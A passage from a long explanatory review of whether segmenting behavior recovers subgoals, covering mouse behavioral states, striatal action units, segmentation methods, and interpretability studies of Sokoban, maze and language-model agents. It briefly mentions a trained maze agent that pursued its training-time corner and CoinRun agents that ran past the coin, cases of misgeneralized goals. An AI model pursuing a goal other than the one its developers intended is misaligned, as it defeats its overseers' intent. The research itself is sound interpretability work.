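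(f − r) · log₂(f / r)

A mouse that moves forward around the ring three times a second and backward once a second scores about 3.2 bits per second. In the mouse model, all five states scored above zero, and social engagement scored about twice as high as the others. But if an observer sorts all behavior into "active" and "inactive", the score is always zero because every switch in one direction must be followed by a switch back, so the same mouse would seem to have no ordered sequences.

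#### Are the states arbitrary?

Vastola and Rajan still think the neural evidence strongly supports the view that these models capture "biologically meaningful structure rather than arbitrary abstractions". They cite the signals for states in the prefrontal cortex and for syllables in the striatum.

Neural correlates alone can't justify this conclusion, because arbitrary categories can have them too. *How Much Does Movement and Location Encoding Impact Prefrontal Cortex Activity?* (Lindsay, Caracheo and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than half of individual medial prefrontal neurons in freely roaming rats responded to limb position, pose, velocity or location. If someone drew random lines dividing the arena floor into five zones, a probe could probably use such neurons to tell which zone a rat was in, even though the zones would mean nothing to the rat.

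The evidence for the mouse states is stronger, because their match with prefrontal activity remains after accounting for movement, the information in that activity changes from state to state, and damage to the region alters the states. These results make it unlikely that the states are arbitrary. They don't show that five is the right number, since a model with four or eight states might match the same recordings. The best check would be to compare several models that predict behavior about equally well and see whether one of them matches prefrontal activity best in new mice.

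### An aim or an opportunity?

A state can be real without being a goal. Psychologists call the actions that an object or surface makes possible its *affordances*. A mouse can run alongside a wall, and it can sniff or climb an unfamiliar object. A mouse that only responded to whatever was nearest would run along walls, sniff objects and follow other mice. It would also have good reason to keep track of the wall while running beside it. The states would reflect what the arena makes possible at each moment, and the mouse would have no outcome in mind.

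The same behavior can also be interpreted in terms of emotion. *Functional specialization of mPFC-BLA and mPFC-NAc pathways in affective state representation* treats time in the corners of an open arena as a sign of relative safety, grooming as a possible way to regulate stress, and wall-sniffing as curiosity or vigilance.

Surroundings probably don't fully explain what mice do, because mice change their behavior even when nothing around them has changed. In *A transition-prone brain state precedes spontaneous behavioral switching*, Wanken, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied mice with their heads held still that occasionally began to run, groom or leave a virtual burrow without instruction. As the title indicates, a particular brain state came before these switches. Internal activity may therefore help determine when a mouse changes its behavior, but an animal can be ready for a change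 without having a goal.

To separate an aim from an opportunity, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other constant. The table gives the predictions for a mouse approaching an unfamiliar object.

| Change | If the mouse responds to its surroundings | If the mouse aims to investigate the object |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a barrier across its path | It follows the barrier as it would any wall | It goes around and continues to the object |
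| Remove the object | It turns to whatever is nearest | It searches where the object was |
| Let it explore an identical object beforehand | It investigates about as much as before | It investigates less |

The barrier is most useful when combined with prefrontal recordings. While going around it, the mouse runs beside a wall but may still be heading for the object. Prefrontal activity during the detour should resemble activity during wall following if it reflects the surroundings, or activity during object investigation if it reflects the mouse's aim.

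Prefrontal activity can persist in this way when animals have learned a task. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* trained a classifier to identify the current pattern of goals from two-second stretches of brain activity, chosen without regard to where the animal was or whether it was moving. The goal signal persisted both while the animals ran and while they stayed still. The first pattern of goals also returned in the last block of the session, so a slow drift in the recordings can't easily explain the result. The mice in the open arena had no assigned goal, so their states need a test of this kind.

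The last row of the table is the weakest test, because mice respond less to anything familiar, whether or not they have an aim. A better test changes how much the mouse values an outcome. Suppose a mouse has learned that one corner provides grain and another sugar water. The experimenter lets it drink its fill of sugar water elsewhere, then returns it to the arena with both corners empty. The two corners now offer the same opportunities, and the mouse can't learn anything new by tasting. If it immediately visits the sugar corner less but still visits the grain corner, its visits depend on the value of the outcome.

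This is harder with spontaneous states because the outcome is unknown. For example, a mouse might follow walls to find shelter. An experimenter could give the mouse a shelter, let it find the shelter, and check whether wall following becomes rarer even though the walls haven't moved. A negative result would rule out only that aim.

### Editing a learned sequence

When an animal is taught a sequence, the experimenter knows both the correct actions and the reward. In *Start/stop signals emerge in nigrostriatal circuits during sequence learning* (2010), Jin and Costa taught mice to perform a particular sequence of actions for a reward. As the mice learned, activity marking the start or end of the sequence appeared in the striatum and the dopamine cells connected to it. This activity didn't reflect timing, speed or the value of the action. Mice with genetically altered striatal circuits didn't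 develop these signals normally and had trouble learning the sequence.

The same pattern appears in other tasks. *Sensory Processing in the Dorsolateral Striatum*, a review, describes rats learning to run a T-shaped maze. At first, striatal neurons fired throughout the run, but after training they fired mainly at the beginning and end. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found bursts of dopamine at the start of learned song sequences. When they suppressed dopamine signaling at those moments, the adult birds' songs gradually and severely deteriorated.

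*Optogenetic editing reveals the hierarchical organization of learned action sequences* (Geddes, Li and Jin, 2018) went further by altering parts of a sequence. Mice had to press a left lever twice and then a right lever twice to get a food pellet, with no signal when they were correct. They might learn this as a chain, in which each press triggers the next, or as two units, "left-left" and "right-right". The order of learning favored units. Standard theories of reward learning predict that mice will learn the four presses in reverse order, but the mice learned the fourth, then the third, then the first, and then the second.

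The researchers recorded from striatal cells in the direct and indirect pathways, which send signals out of the striatum by different routes. In some mice they killed the cells of one pathway, and in others they used half-second pulses of light to activate a pathway just after a particular press.

| | Direct pathway | Indirect pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Cells active at the switch from left to right | 6% | 31% |
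| Main effect of killing the cells | Trouble starting the sequence | Trouble switching to the right lever |
| Effect of light during the left presses | Often one extra left press | The mouse drops the current unit and performs the next one normally |

The indirect-pathway result is hard to explain with a simple chain. If each press triggered the next, cutting short the left presses should have disrupted the right ones too, but the mice made the right presses with the usual timing and number. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* describes the effect as a fast switch to the next unit, which would fit the cells normally active at that point. The cell-killing results are harder to interpret because both groups of mice switched levers less often than healthy mice. Still, the light experiments come close to causal correspondence, since changing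 activity inside the animal removed one segment and left the next intact.

Spontaneous behavior may not work the same way. In *Cortical and striatal circuits together encode transitions in natural behavior*, Sjöbom, Tamtè and colleagues (2020) recorded activity in the motor cortex and striatum of rats grooming themselves. This activity was strongly related to changes from one action to another, and the researchers suggest that longer grooming sequences emerge from step-by-step control of these changes. If so, an observer could find a reliable grooming sequence that the brain never handled as one unit.

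A unit in the brain doesn't have to be a subgoal either. Suppose the memorizer in the grid stored its twelve moves as three lists, one for each segment. Deleting the second list would remove the walk to the door and leave the other two segments intact, but the agent still wouldn't represent any outcome. The mice may have stored "left-left" in the same way. To find out, an experimenter could make the left lever jam after one press. A mouse that aims to complete two presses should keep trying, while one that is running through a stored unit should go on to the right lever.

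Desrochers (2015) notes in *Habit Learning by Naive Macaques is Marked by Response Sharpening* that after enough training, signals in the rodent striatum at the end of an action sequence stay the same even when the reward loses its value. These signals can therefore mark where a habit ends without showing that the animal still wants the reward.

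## Can segmentation recover subgoals that are known in advance?

If a method finds five behavioral states in a mouse, researchers can compare them with brain recordings, but they can't look up the true number. Some researchers therefore test their methods on systems they already understand.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had worked out from photographs of the chip how all 3,510 transistors connect, so a simulation could give the state of every transistor at every moment. The chip's "behaviors" were the start-up phases of the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and applied standard neuroscience methods.

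| Method | What it found | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some removals stopped only one game | The transistors do simple jobs, such as addition, for any program |
| Relate each transistor's activity to screen brightness | A strong relation for a few transistors | The five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
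| Test whether one region's activity helps predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator | This is true, but in *Pitfall* the method missed the influence in the other direction |
| Summarize all activity with six signals | Signals that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both are real, but they don't explain how the chip carries out instructions |

Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Someone who didn't know the design might have called one of the remaining transistors a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". The last row shows a decodable correspondence with a variable the chip uses, but this reveals little about how the chip is organized.

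Brains differ from processors in many ways, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too freely. They also think the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game. Their results show that a method can produce orderly, repeatable findings whose obvious interpretation is wrong, though not that these methods fail on brains. Such errors are hard to notice without a known answer.

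### Planted sequences

Earlier tests of LOVE and CompILE, two methods that divide recordings into skills, had a known answer because the demonstrators worked through a list of objects. Harvey and colleagues also tested whether a method could recover how the skills fit together. After HiSD labels the segments, a second program replaces each pair of skills that occurs more than once with a new symbol. It repeats this until each recording becomes a tree, with single skills at the bottom and longer routines above them. The researchers ran the same program on the correct labels and compared how many different trees the two sets of labels produced across 500 recordings.

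| Task | Correct labels | HiSD | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone, any order | 9 | 9 | 499 |
| Stone pickaxe, fixed order | 1 | 36 | 500 |
| Stone pickaxe, varying order | 7 | 47 | 500 |
| Minecraft, 14 kinds of skill | 151 | 500 | 500 |

In the first task, OMPN's segments overlapped with the correct ones more than HiSD's did (75% against 63%, averaged over several runs), but OMPN produced a different tree for almost every recording. Small errors that barely affect the overlap can change the order of the labels, and the tree depends entirely on that order. Such errors also explain HiSD's fixed-order result, where the demonstrator followed one recipe every time but labeling errors made it look like 36 different recipes. A good boundary score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the plan behind the boundaries.

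A method can also fail even when it can represent the right answer. Kipf and colleagues trained one version of CompILE with the true boundaries, and it recovered 99.8% of them in sequences of three targets, far more than the usual version. So the network could learn the right segmentation, but its usual training objective didn't reliably produce it.

### Subgoals inside a network that predicts behavior

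Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, used tasks with known subgoals and also examined a network's internals. Their expert agents had to step on colored squares in a set order, and stepping on the wrong color ended the attempt. One environment was a seven-by-seven grid with eight colors and four walls. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to reach four colors by controlling its eight joints.

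For the ant, each color was a subgoal. In the grid, each subgoal was a pair of colors: A (colors 0 and 1), B (2 and 3), C (4 and 5) or D (6 and 7). The experts performed 16 training tasks in each environment, and every task had three subgoals, such as A, C, B in the grid. The test task in each environment was longer than the training tasks, and none of its transitions between subgoals had occurred in training. The grid's test task was A, B, C, D, A, B.

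The researchers trained a network on recordings of the experts by minimizing

Σₜ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) − λ ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ) ]

where o is an observation, a is an action, and λ sets how much it matters to predict the next observation. For the grid they used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and for the ant a recurrent network. The recordings contained no rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels. But an expert's next move depends on where it is going, so a network that can work out the destination will predict better.

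#### Reading the subgoal

Linear probes on the grid network identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onward. Random guessing among the four subgoals would give 25%. The probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the expert moved and its destination became clearer.

So the network carries information about the subgoal, but someone who knew the 16 tasks could do better than 50% just by noting which colors the expert had stepped on. At the start, all four subgoals are possible. After each completed subgoal, the training tasks leave only two possibilities for the next, and once the expert steps on the first color of a pair, the subgoal is certain. If the tasks are equally common and the walks between colors equally long, this observer would be right about 70% of the time. Either the network hasn't inferred everything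 it could, or a linear probe can't recover some of what it has inferred.

#### Steering the network

The next experiment tested whether changing the network's activity would make it pursue a chosen subgoal. A network of this kind passes a list of numbers, e, from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. The researchers changed this list in the middle of the network:

e ← e + U e

Each subgoal had its own matrix U. The researchers trained these matrices with the true labels and left the network itself unchanged. When they switched the matrices on in the order each new, longer test task required, the network completed the tasks with a high success rate.

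That is good evidence of causal correspondence, and stronger than the probe results. The network still had to navigate around walls and, in the ant's case, control eight joints, so most of the skill must have come from the network rather than U. Steering worked best near the middle layers, whereas probes could decode the subgoal from there nearly to the last layer. By the last layers the network has probably converted the subgoal into a particular move, so changing the subgoal there is too late to affect the move.

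However, the researchers trained U to produce the behavior they wanted, and U might do this by pushing the network into a state it never enters on its own. An interchange intervention would instead have copied activity from a run with a different subgoal, which tests the states the network normally uses.

### Finding the switches without labels

Those matrices depended on labels, which an observer of an unfamiliar agent wouldn't have. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore built a second network, the *metacontroller*, which has to discover both the subgoals and the times when they change. At each step it does four things:

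1. An encoder proposes a code z̃ₜ, a list of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μₜ and variance Σₜ.
2. A switch outputs βₜ, a number from 0 to 1.
3. The metacontroller combines the proposal with the previous code: zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁.
4. A decoder turns zₜ into a matrix Uₜ, which steers the first network as before.

If βₜ is 0, the old code stays in place, and if it is 1, the new code replaces it. During this training, the encoder uses the whole recording, including the future. An expert heading for red may begin with the same moves as one heading for green, so the two can be told apart only by their later moves. The switch uses only the past, so it can also operate when the future is unknown.

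The metacontroller learns by minimizing

Σₜ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z₁, …, zₜ) + α D(N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) ]

The first term is low when the steered network predicts the expert's actions well. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's proposal is from a standard normal distribution that stays the same whatever the expert does. The constant α sets the weight of this divergence.

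This second term explains why the metacontroller might switch rarely, even though the loss contains no separate penalty for switching. Suppose a code is a single number, and a proposal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats to the term. While the switch is at 0, the metacontroller does not use new proposals, so they can match the standard distribution, which adds nothing. Keeping a code for 20 steps therefore adds 3.8 nats in total, while sending an equally informative one at every step adds 76.

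With the first network frozen, the switch learned to stay near 0 and jump close to 1 when the expert's subgoal changed. Kobayashi and colleagues call the segmentation "essentially perfect", even for the ant, whose movements are continuous. Their evidence is plots of example recordings. They didn't calculate an F1 score, so the result can't be compared directly with LOVE's 0.92.

### The same loss, the wrong segments

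The result changed when the researchers trained both networks together on the same loss. For most values of α, the metacontroller switched only once, at the beginning. This put the whole trajectory into a single segment, which is one of the degenerate solutions that Jiang and colleagues had described for likelihood-based methods.

The loss can be lower with a single switch if the first network can learn to carry out a whole task from one code. Identifying one of 16 equally common tasks takes at least ln 16, or about 2.8 nats. Identifying three subgoals separately, with four possibilities each time, takes 3 × ln 4, or about 4.2 nats.

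To compare the two cases, the researchers varied α and plotted each solution's rate and distortion. The *rate* is the divergence term, roughly how much information the codes supply. The *distortion* is the error in predicting actions. The loss is distortion + α × rate, so a larger α favors solutions that use less information. The invented numbers below, with α set at 0.5, show how freezing the network can change which solution has the lowest loss.

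| Solution | Rate | Distortion, frozen | Loss, frozen | Distortion, trained together | Loss, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One switch at the start | 3 | 30 | 31.5 | 10 | **11.5** |
| A switch at each new subgoal | 4 | 10 | **12** | 10 | 12 |
| Many more switches | 12 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 15 |

When the first network is frozen, it needs a new code for each subgoal because a single code can't take it through the whole task. In this example, switching at each subgoal then gives the lowest loss for any α between 0.125 and 20. When the first network can adapt, one code predicts the actions just as well and adds less to the loss, so a single switch gives the lowest loss at the same α.

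The real curves had this shape. With the frozen network, the curve had a gap just below the rate at which the switches matched the subgoals, and using slightly less information made the predictions much worse. The correct segmentation therefore minimized the loss over a wide range of α. The gap disappeared with joint training.

A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee the right segments. In a related but rare failure on the colored frames, LOVE weighted brevity too heavily and produced a message that was shorter than the shortest accurate one and reproduced the frames imperfectly.

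The loss and the experts were the same whether the network was frozen or trained jointly, but only the frozen network led to switches at the subgoals. Those switches can't come from the recordings and the loss alone, so they must partly reflect how the network had already organized its predictions. For the ant, joint training started from the pretrained network, so that organization was present at the beginning and training did not preserve it.

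LOVE found the boundaries between objects in a similar grid without a frozen network, so Kobayashi and colleagues' conclusion that one is essential for discovering these units is too strong as a general claim. Their evidence is somewhat narrow even for their own method, because they made each comparison with one pretrained network, chosen at random, and judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals.

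#### Do the codes stand for subgoals?

Correct boundaries don't guarantee correct labels, so the researchers also tested what the codes do. They let the metacontroller run with random codes, collected the ones that were active when the ant reached a particular color, and inserted them into new situations. When they inserted a "go to blue" code at step 30, the ant sometimes turned around and headed for blue. Overall, the share of runs that reached the chosen color rose from 23% to 36%. For transitions between two colors that had never followed each other in training, it rose from 10% to 24%.

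The codes clearly affect where the ant goes, but they usually fail to get it to the intended color. This may be partly because the researchers collected the codes from random runs, where a code could be active when the ant reached a color without having sent it there. Still, the segments' timing was much closer to perfect than the codes' control over the ant.

### How CompILE fared at learning new tasks

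Kobayashi and colleagues then used the codes for reinforcement learning. The agent received a reward of 1 only if it completed the whole test task. Ordinary training adjusts single actions, and it had almost no rewards to learn from because the pretrained network completed the task by chance only about once in a million attempts. In their method, *internal RL*, a new policy replaces the encoder and chooses a code each time the switch fires. The policy makes only a few decisions per attempt, and it learned to complete the task at a high rate.

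Every alternative the researchers tried failed within a million attempts, including CompILE, whose success rate stayed near zero. This result measures learning and doesn't show where CompILE placed its boundaries. The researchers had also adapted CompILE to fit their own system. For example, it received raw observations, while the metacontroller received the network's internal activity.

Learning can also fail for reasons unrelated to the boundaries. A version of the metacontroller that had to switch at every step began with a high success rate compared with the alternatives but didn't improve. CompILE was useful in another setting, where Harvey and colleagues gave an agent its skills for making a wooden pickaxe in Craftax. That agent earned about 0.7 of a possible reward of 1, while an agent with only single actions never solved the task.

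### Whose subgoals were they?

The switches match the subgoals impressively well, but it is less clear that the experts themselves had those subgoals. In the grid, the experts followed the shortest path to the colors in the required order, which doesn't require grouping the colors into pairs. Walking from color 0 to color 1 is the same kind of problem as walking from color 1 to color 4, and an expert that aimed at one color at a time would have six subgoals in a training task instead of three. The pairs exist because the researchers wrote the tasks so that color 1 always follows color 0. Once the expert has reached color 0, its next destination is certain, so the metacontroller doesn't need a new code. Its switches therefore mark the points where the task becomes unpredictable, which may not be the points where the expert changes its aim.

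To make training easier, the researchers gave the ant's experts an arrow for every square of the floor, pointing along the shortest path to the next color. An expert could do its job by following the arrow on its current square, without representing the color. In that case the subgoal would be in the program that drew the arrows. The metacontroller would find the same boundaries whether or not the experts represented the color, because the network it steers learned only from the experts' observations and actions.

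The recordings were also unusually well suited to segmentation. The first network worked despite random mistakes by the experts, but the metacontroller found the subgoals more easily when the demonstrations were close to optimal, so the researchers trained it on cleaned-up behavior. Every task consisted of separate subgoals, which suits the loss's assumption that each new code is independent of the last. The method was not tested on an expert with one unchanging objective, an important omission it shares with PRISM, the method that divided mouse behavior by intention.

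Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their setting is controlled and leave larger models for future work. No independent replication appears to have been published. In language models, Lubana and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, take a related approach with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into simpler features. Their version accounts for how activity changes over time, and it identified boundaries between events, a task on which existing versions did poorly. But these events are in the text the model reads, and a model can track them without having any subgoals.

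The same is true of the network in the grid. When it processes a recording of an expert heading for color 4, its activity encodes a prediction of where the expert is going, much as a person watching might guess the destination. If the network were choosing the moves, this prediction could work as a subgoal, because it would affect where the agent went. The steering experiments show that such a state can control behavior over many steps. But the probes read the network's activity while it was predicting the expert's moves, and in the most successful steering tests, the researchers chose the destination.

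## What do trained agents represent while they pursue a goal?

A network that predicts an expert's moves can track the expert's subgoals without having any of its own, so it is better to look for subgoals in agents that choose their own moves. The agent whose internals researchers have studied most thoroughly plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. An observer would probably segment a game box by box, with each segment covering the walk to a box and the pushes that move it to a target.

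The network is a DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers and runs all three in sequence three times before each move. Each run through the layers is a *tick*. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the grid, and the values of one of these numbers across the grid form a *channel*. Reinforcement learning set all the weights. The network has no built-in model of what its moves do and no built-in procedure for searching through them, but it solves more levels when it gets extra ticks before its first move, as a planner would.

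### Reading a plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both probes could also output "never". For comparison, they trained the same probes on the picture of the level. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five possible outputs, using the network's middle layer.

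| What the probe receives | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Picture, three-by-three patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activity, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Activity, three-by-three patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The picture shows only where things are now, so the gap suggests that the network has already computed much of where they will go. A one-square probe has only 160 parameters, so it can compute little of this itself.

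The decoded directions usually form routes from boxes to targets, and Bush and colleagues could follow the routes as they developed. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, the first route for a box ran down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the route had changed to a longer way round. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target.

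A test with corridors supports the idea that these changes come from some kind of search. The agent started beside a box that it could push straight onto a target, but doing so would seal off a corridor with another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but it had to stand still for three steps first to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. We would expect this delay if a route has to be built back from the far end before it can affect the first move.

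To check whether the agent uses the routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels that it could solve in a short way or a long way. They changed the activity g at certain squares to

g + w

where w is the vector that the probe uses to recognize one of its answers. Along the short way they added the vector for "never", and at the start of the long way they added the vector for the direction that led into it. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

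| Layer | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between vectors, so just disturbing the short route is sometimes enough. The probes' vectors did clearly better in every layer. This is good evidence of causal correspondence, but it shows that the agent follows a stored route, which is not the same as having a subgoal.

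### How a route grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the routes without a probe by manually inspecting the 96 channels of another network of the same design. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, activity at a square indicates how a box or the agent will move from there. For example, one channel is active wherever a box will go right.

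They then erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute them from the current picture. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

The weights between these channels show how the network builds a route. Suppose a box is several squares to the left of a target, with open floor between them. The weights that process the picture activate the "right" channel on a few squares near the box and near the target. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy that activity from square to square, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two stretches meet. Some kernels extend routes around corners, but they are weaker, so routes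 run straight where they can.

At a wall, the activity turns negative, and the same kernels carry the negative values back along the route. This weakens the route to the dead end, so another route can replace it. When the researchers made the negative values at one wall positive, the network's route went straight through the wall. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

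One of their experiments shows that inferring preferences from behavior can mislead. The agent usually takes short routes and loses 0.1 points of reward with every step, so an observer would say that it prefers short routes. The researchers inserted two unfinished routes into the network's activity, one 13 squares long and the other seven. The agent took the longer route when both were missing two squares, but took the shorter one when the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two.

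The network therefore doesn't compare lengths when it chooses a route. Short routes normally win because they take fewer ticks to complete. A separate output, which estimates future reward during training, probably does reflect the plan's length, but the agent's moves don't depend on it. "Prefers short routes" predicts the agent's behavior well in ordinary levels, even though no part of the network that chooses the route represents length.

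### One box at a time, or all of them?

Routes for several boxes can be present in the network from the first few moves, and Bush and colleagues found that it often extends more than one of them in a single tick. A path channel indicates that a box on a given square will go right, but not which box. The routes are therefore not organized in the observer's units. If they were, some part of the network's activity would represent the current box and change when the agent moved on to the next.

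The network separates nearer moves from later ones, but it divides them at different points than an observer would. Some channels mostly represent moves up to ten steps ahead, and others represent moves about ten to 50 steps ahead. The long-range channels are useful when two boxes will cross the same square. Suppose the first box will cross it moving right and the second will later cross it moving down. The short-range "right" channel suppresses the short-range "down" channel, so a long-range channel stores the later move until the first box has passed. The short-range "down" channel then becomes active. This switch can easily happen while the agent is still pushing the first box, in the middle of what an observer would call one segment.

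An earlier study from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), came closer to testing the observer's segments directly. The researchers trained probes to identify which box the agent would next move and which target it would next fill. They then edited the network's activity to change each probe's reading and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. The "best case" column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives they tried had the intended effect.

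| What the probe reads | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

It is fairly easy to decode which box the agent will push next, but changing that representation rarely changed what the agent did. So a segment such as "push box 2" matches something decodable in the agent, but there is little sign that this representation causes the behavior.

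The editing method may be part of the problem. Edits to the agent's direction worked in at most 20.7% of cases when the researchers used a probe, but in 53.2% when they later edited the agent's path channels directly. A better method might also make edits to the next box work more often. No channel on their list represents the next box, though 21 of the 96 have no clear interpretation.

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second, and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Segmenting this behavior by box would produce at least three segments, while the network represents two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain what determines when the agent switches boxes. If the network has a variable for the current box, I expect researchers to find it in that switching mechanism.

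Of the three agents in the walled grid, this network most resembles the route planner, except that it keeps revising its routes. In some of Bush and colleagues' levels, a wall appeared across a route after the first step, and the network found a way around it. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a roundabout route for four steps and then stopped, the agent switched to a shorter one. They also tested a network that has no memory between moves and so must plan again at each one. A probe could still read the directions of the boxes from it, with an F1 of 84.5%. An observer could easily mistake such an agent for one that keeps the same subgoal from move to move.

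Each delivery could still count as a subgoal, because every complete route ends at a target and part of the route grows from that target. The agent would then have up to four subgoals at once, while a segmentation assigns only one to each stretch of behavior.

The group's two papers describe the network's planning differently. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The later paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The two descriptions are compatible, and "mesa-optimizer" is a reasonable name, if directions compete at individual squares and nothing scores whole plans.

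### Walking in circles

At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box. Each step reduces its reward, so the loop looks wasteful. An observer would probably label the segment "idle" or "exploring", although the agent can see the whole level and has nothing to explore. Inverse reinforcement learning might explain the loop by assigning a separate reward to those squares.

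Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the loops give the network time to finish its plan. They recorded 13,702 loops in medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. In a set of hard levels, they used the box probe to compare the plan at steps inside loops with the plan at the same point in other games.

| | In loops | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start (F1) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
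| Gain in accuracy per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent tends to walk in loops when its plan is poor, and its plan improves faster than usual during these loops. But plans that start out worse also have more room to improve, so the interventions are more convincing than this correlation. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. In another test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to loop and instead made it stand still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, its next 30 or more steps matched those it would have taken after the loop. The loops evidently helped mainly by giving the agent time.

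In another experiment, newly trained agents could also stand still, for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps they spent looping or waiting stayed roughly the same. Some loops may be accidents, but most seem to occur because training rewarded the extra computation.

The paper calls this pacing "purposeful", which is harder to justify. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop had an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The network seems to represent only weakly that it is looping, and there is no evidence that it represents extra time as an outcome to aim for. Training may have produced an agent that wanders harmlessly until one route becomes strong enough to follow, in which case the segment would serve a function but not reflect a subgoal.

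The agent also walks in circles when a level has become unsolvable, and continues until time runs out. A method that groups segments by movement would probably put these circles together with the useful ones.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Before the Sokoban studies, Mini and colleagues looked for a goal inside a simpler agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The agent was a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in a maze, and it came from the same research project as the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner, depending on the layout.

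Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position. By editing those channels, or by combining activity from different runs, they could steer the mouse toward a location they chose without moving the cheese. They could only partly control the mouse, which fits their conclusion that the network had several goals and stored information about the cheese in more than one part of it.

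This activity is closer to the definition of a subgoal than a path channel is, because it represents a destination and affects where the agent goes. (The cheese was a final goal, but the same test would work for an intermediate one.) The edits may have changed the mouse's goal or only where the network registered the cheese. The second change would be enough to redirect a mouse that was seeking cheese, just as moving the actual cheese would. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to redirect the mouse while a probe could still decode the cheese's true position from the network.

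Mini and colleagues found where the maze agent represents its destination, but not how it turns that destination into a route. The Sokoban work has since explained how one kind of network does this. It is also a reason to be cautious about extending the maze result, because in Sokoban, changing the represented directions along a route redirected the agent best, while the next target was among the hardest things to change.

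### A language model and a useless key

Both of these agents were small networks trained on a single game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a text grid, with one symbol per square, and instructions to reach a goal square. It wrote out some reasoning before each move.

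In plain grids 7 to 15 squares wide, the model made more mistakes as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Flipping or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. The researchers then tested three settings with keys. The first had a key and a locked door, like the walled grid from the first section. The second had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The third had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers compared it with the same grids without the key.

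| Setting | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two routes, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

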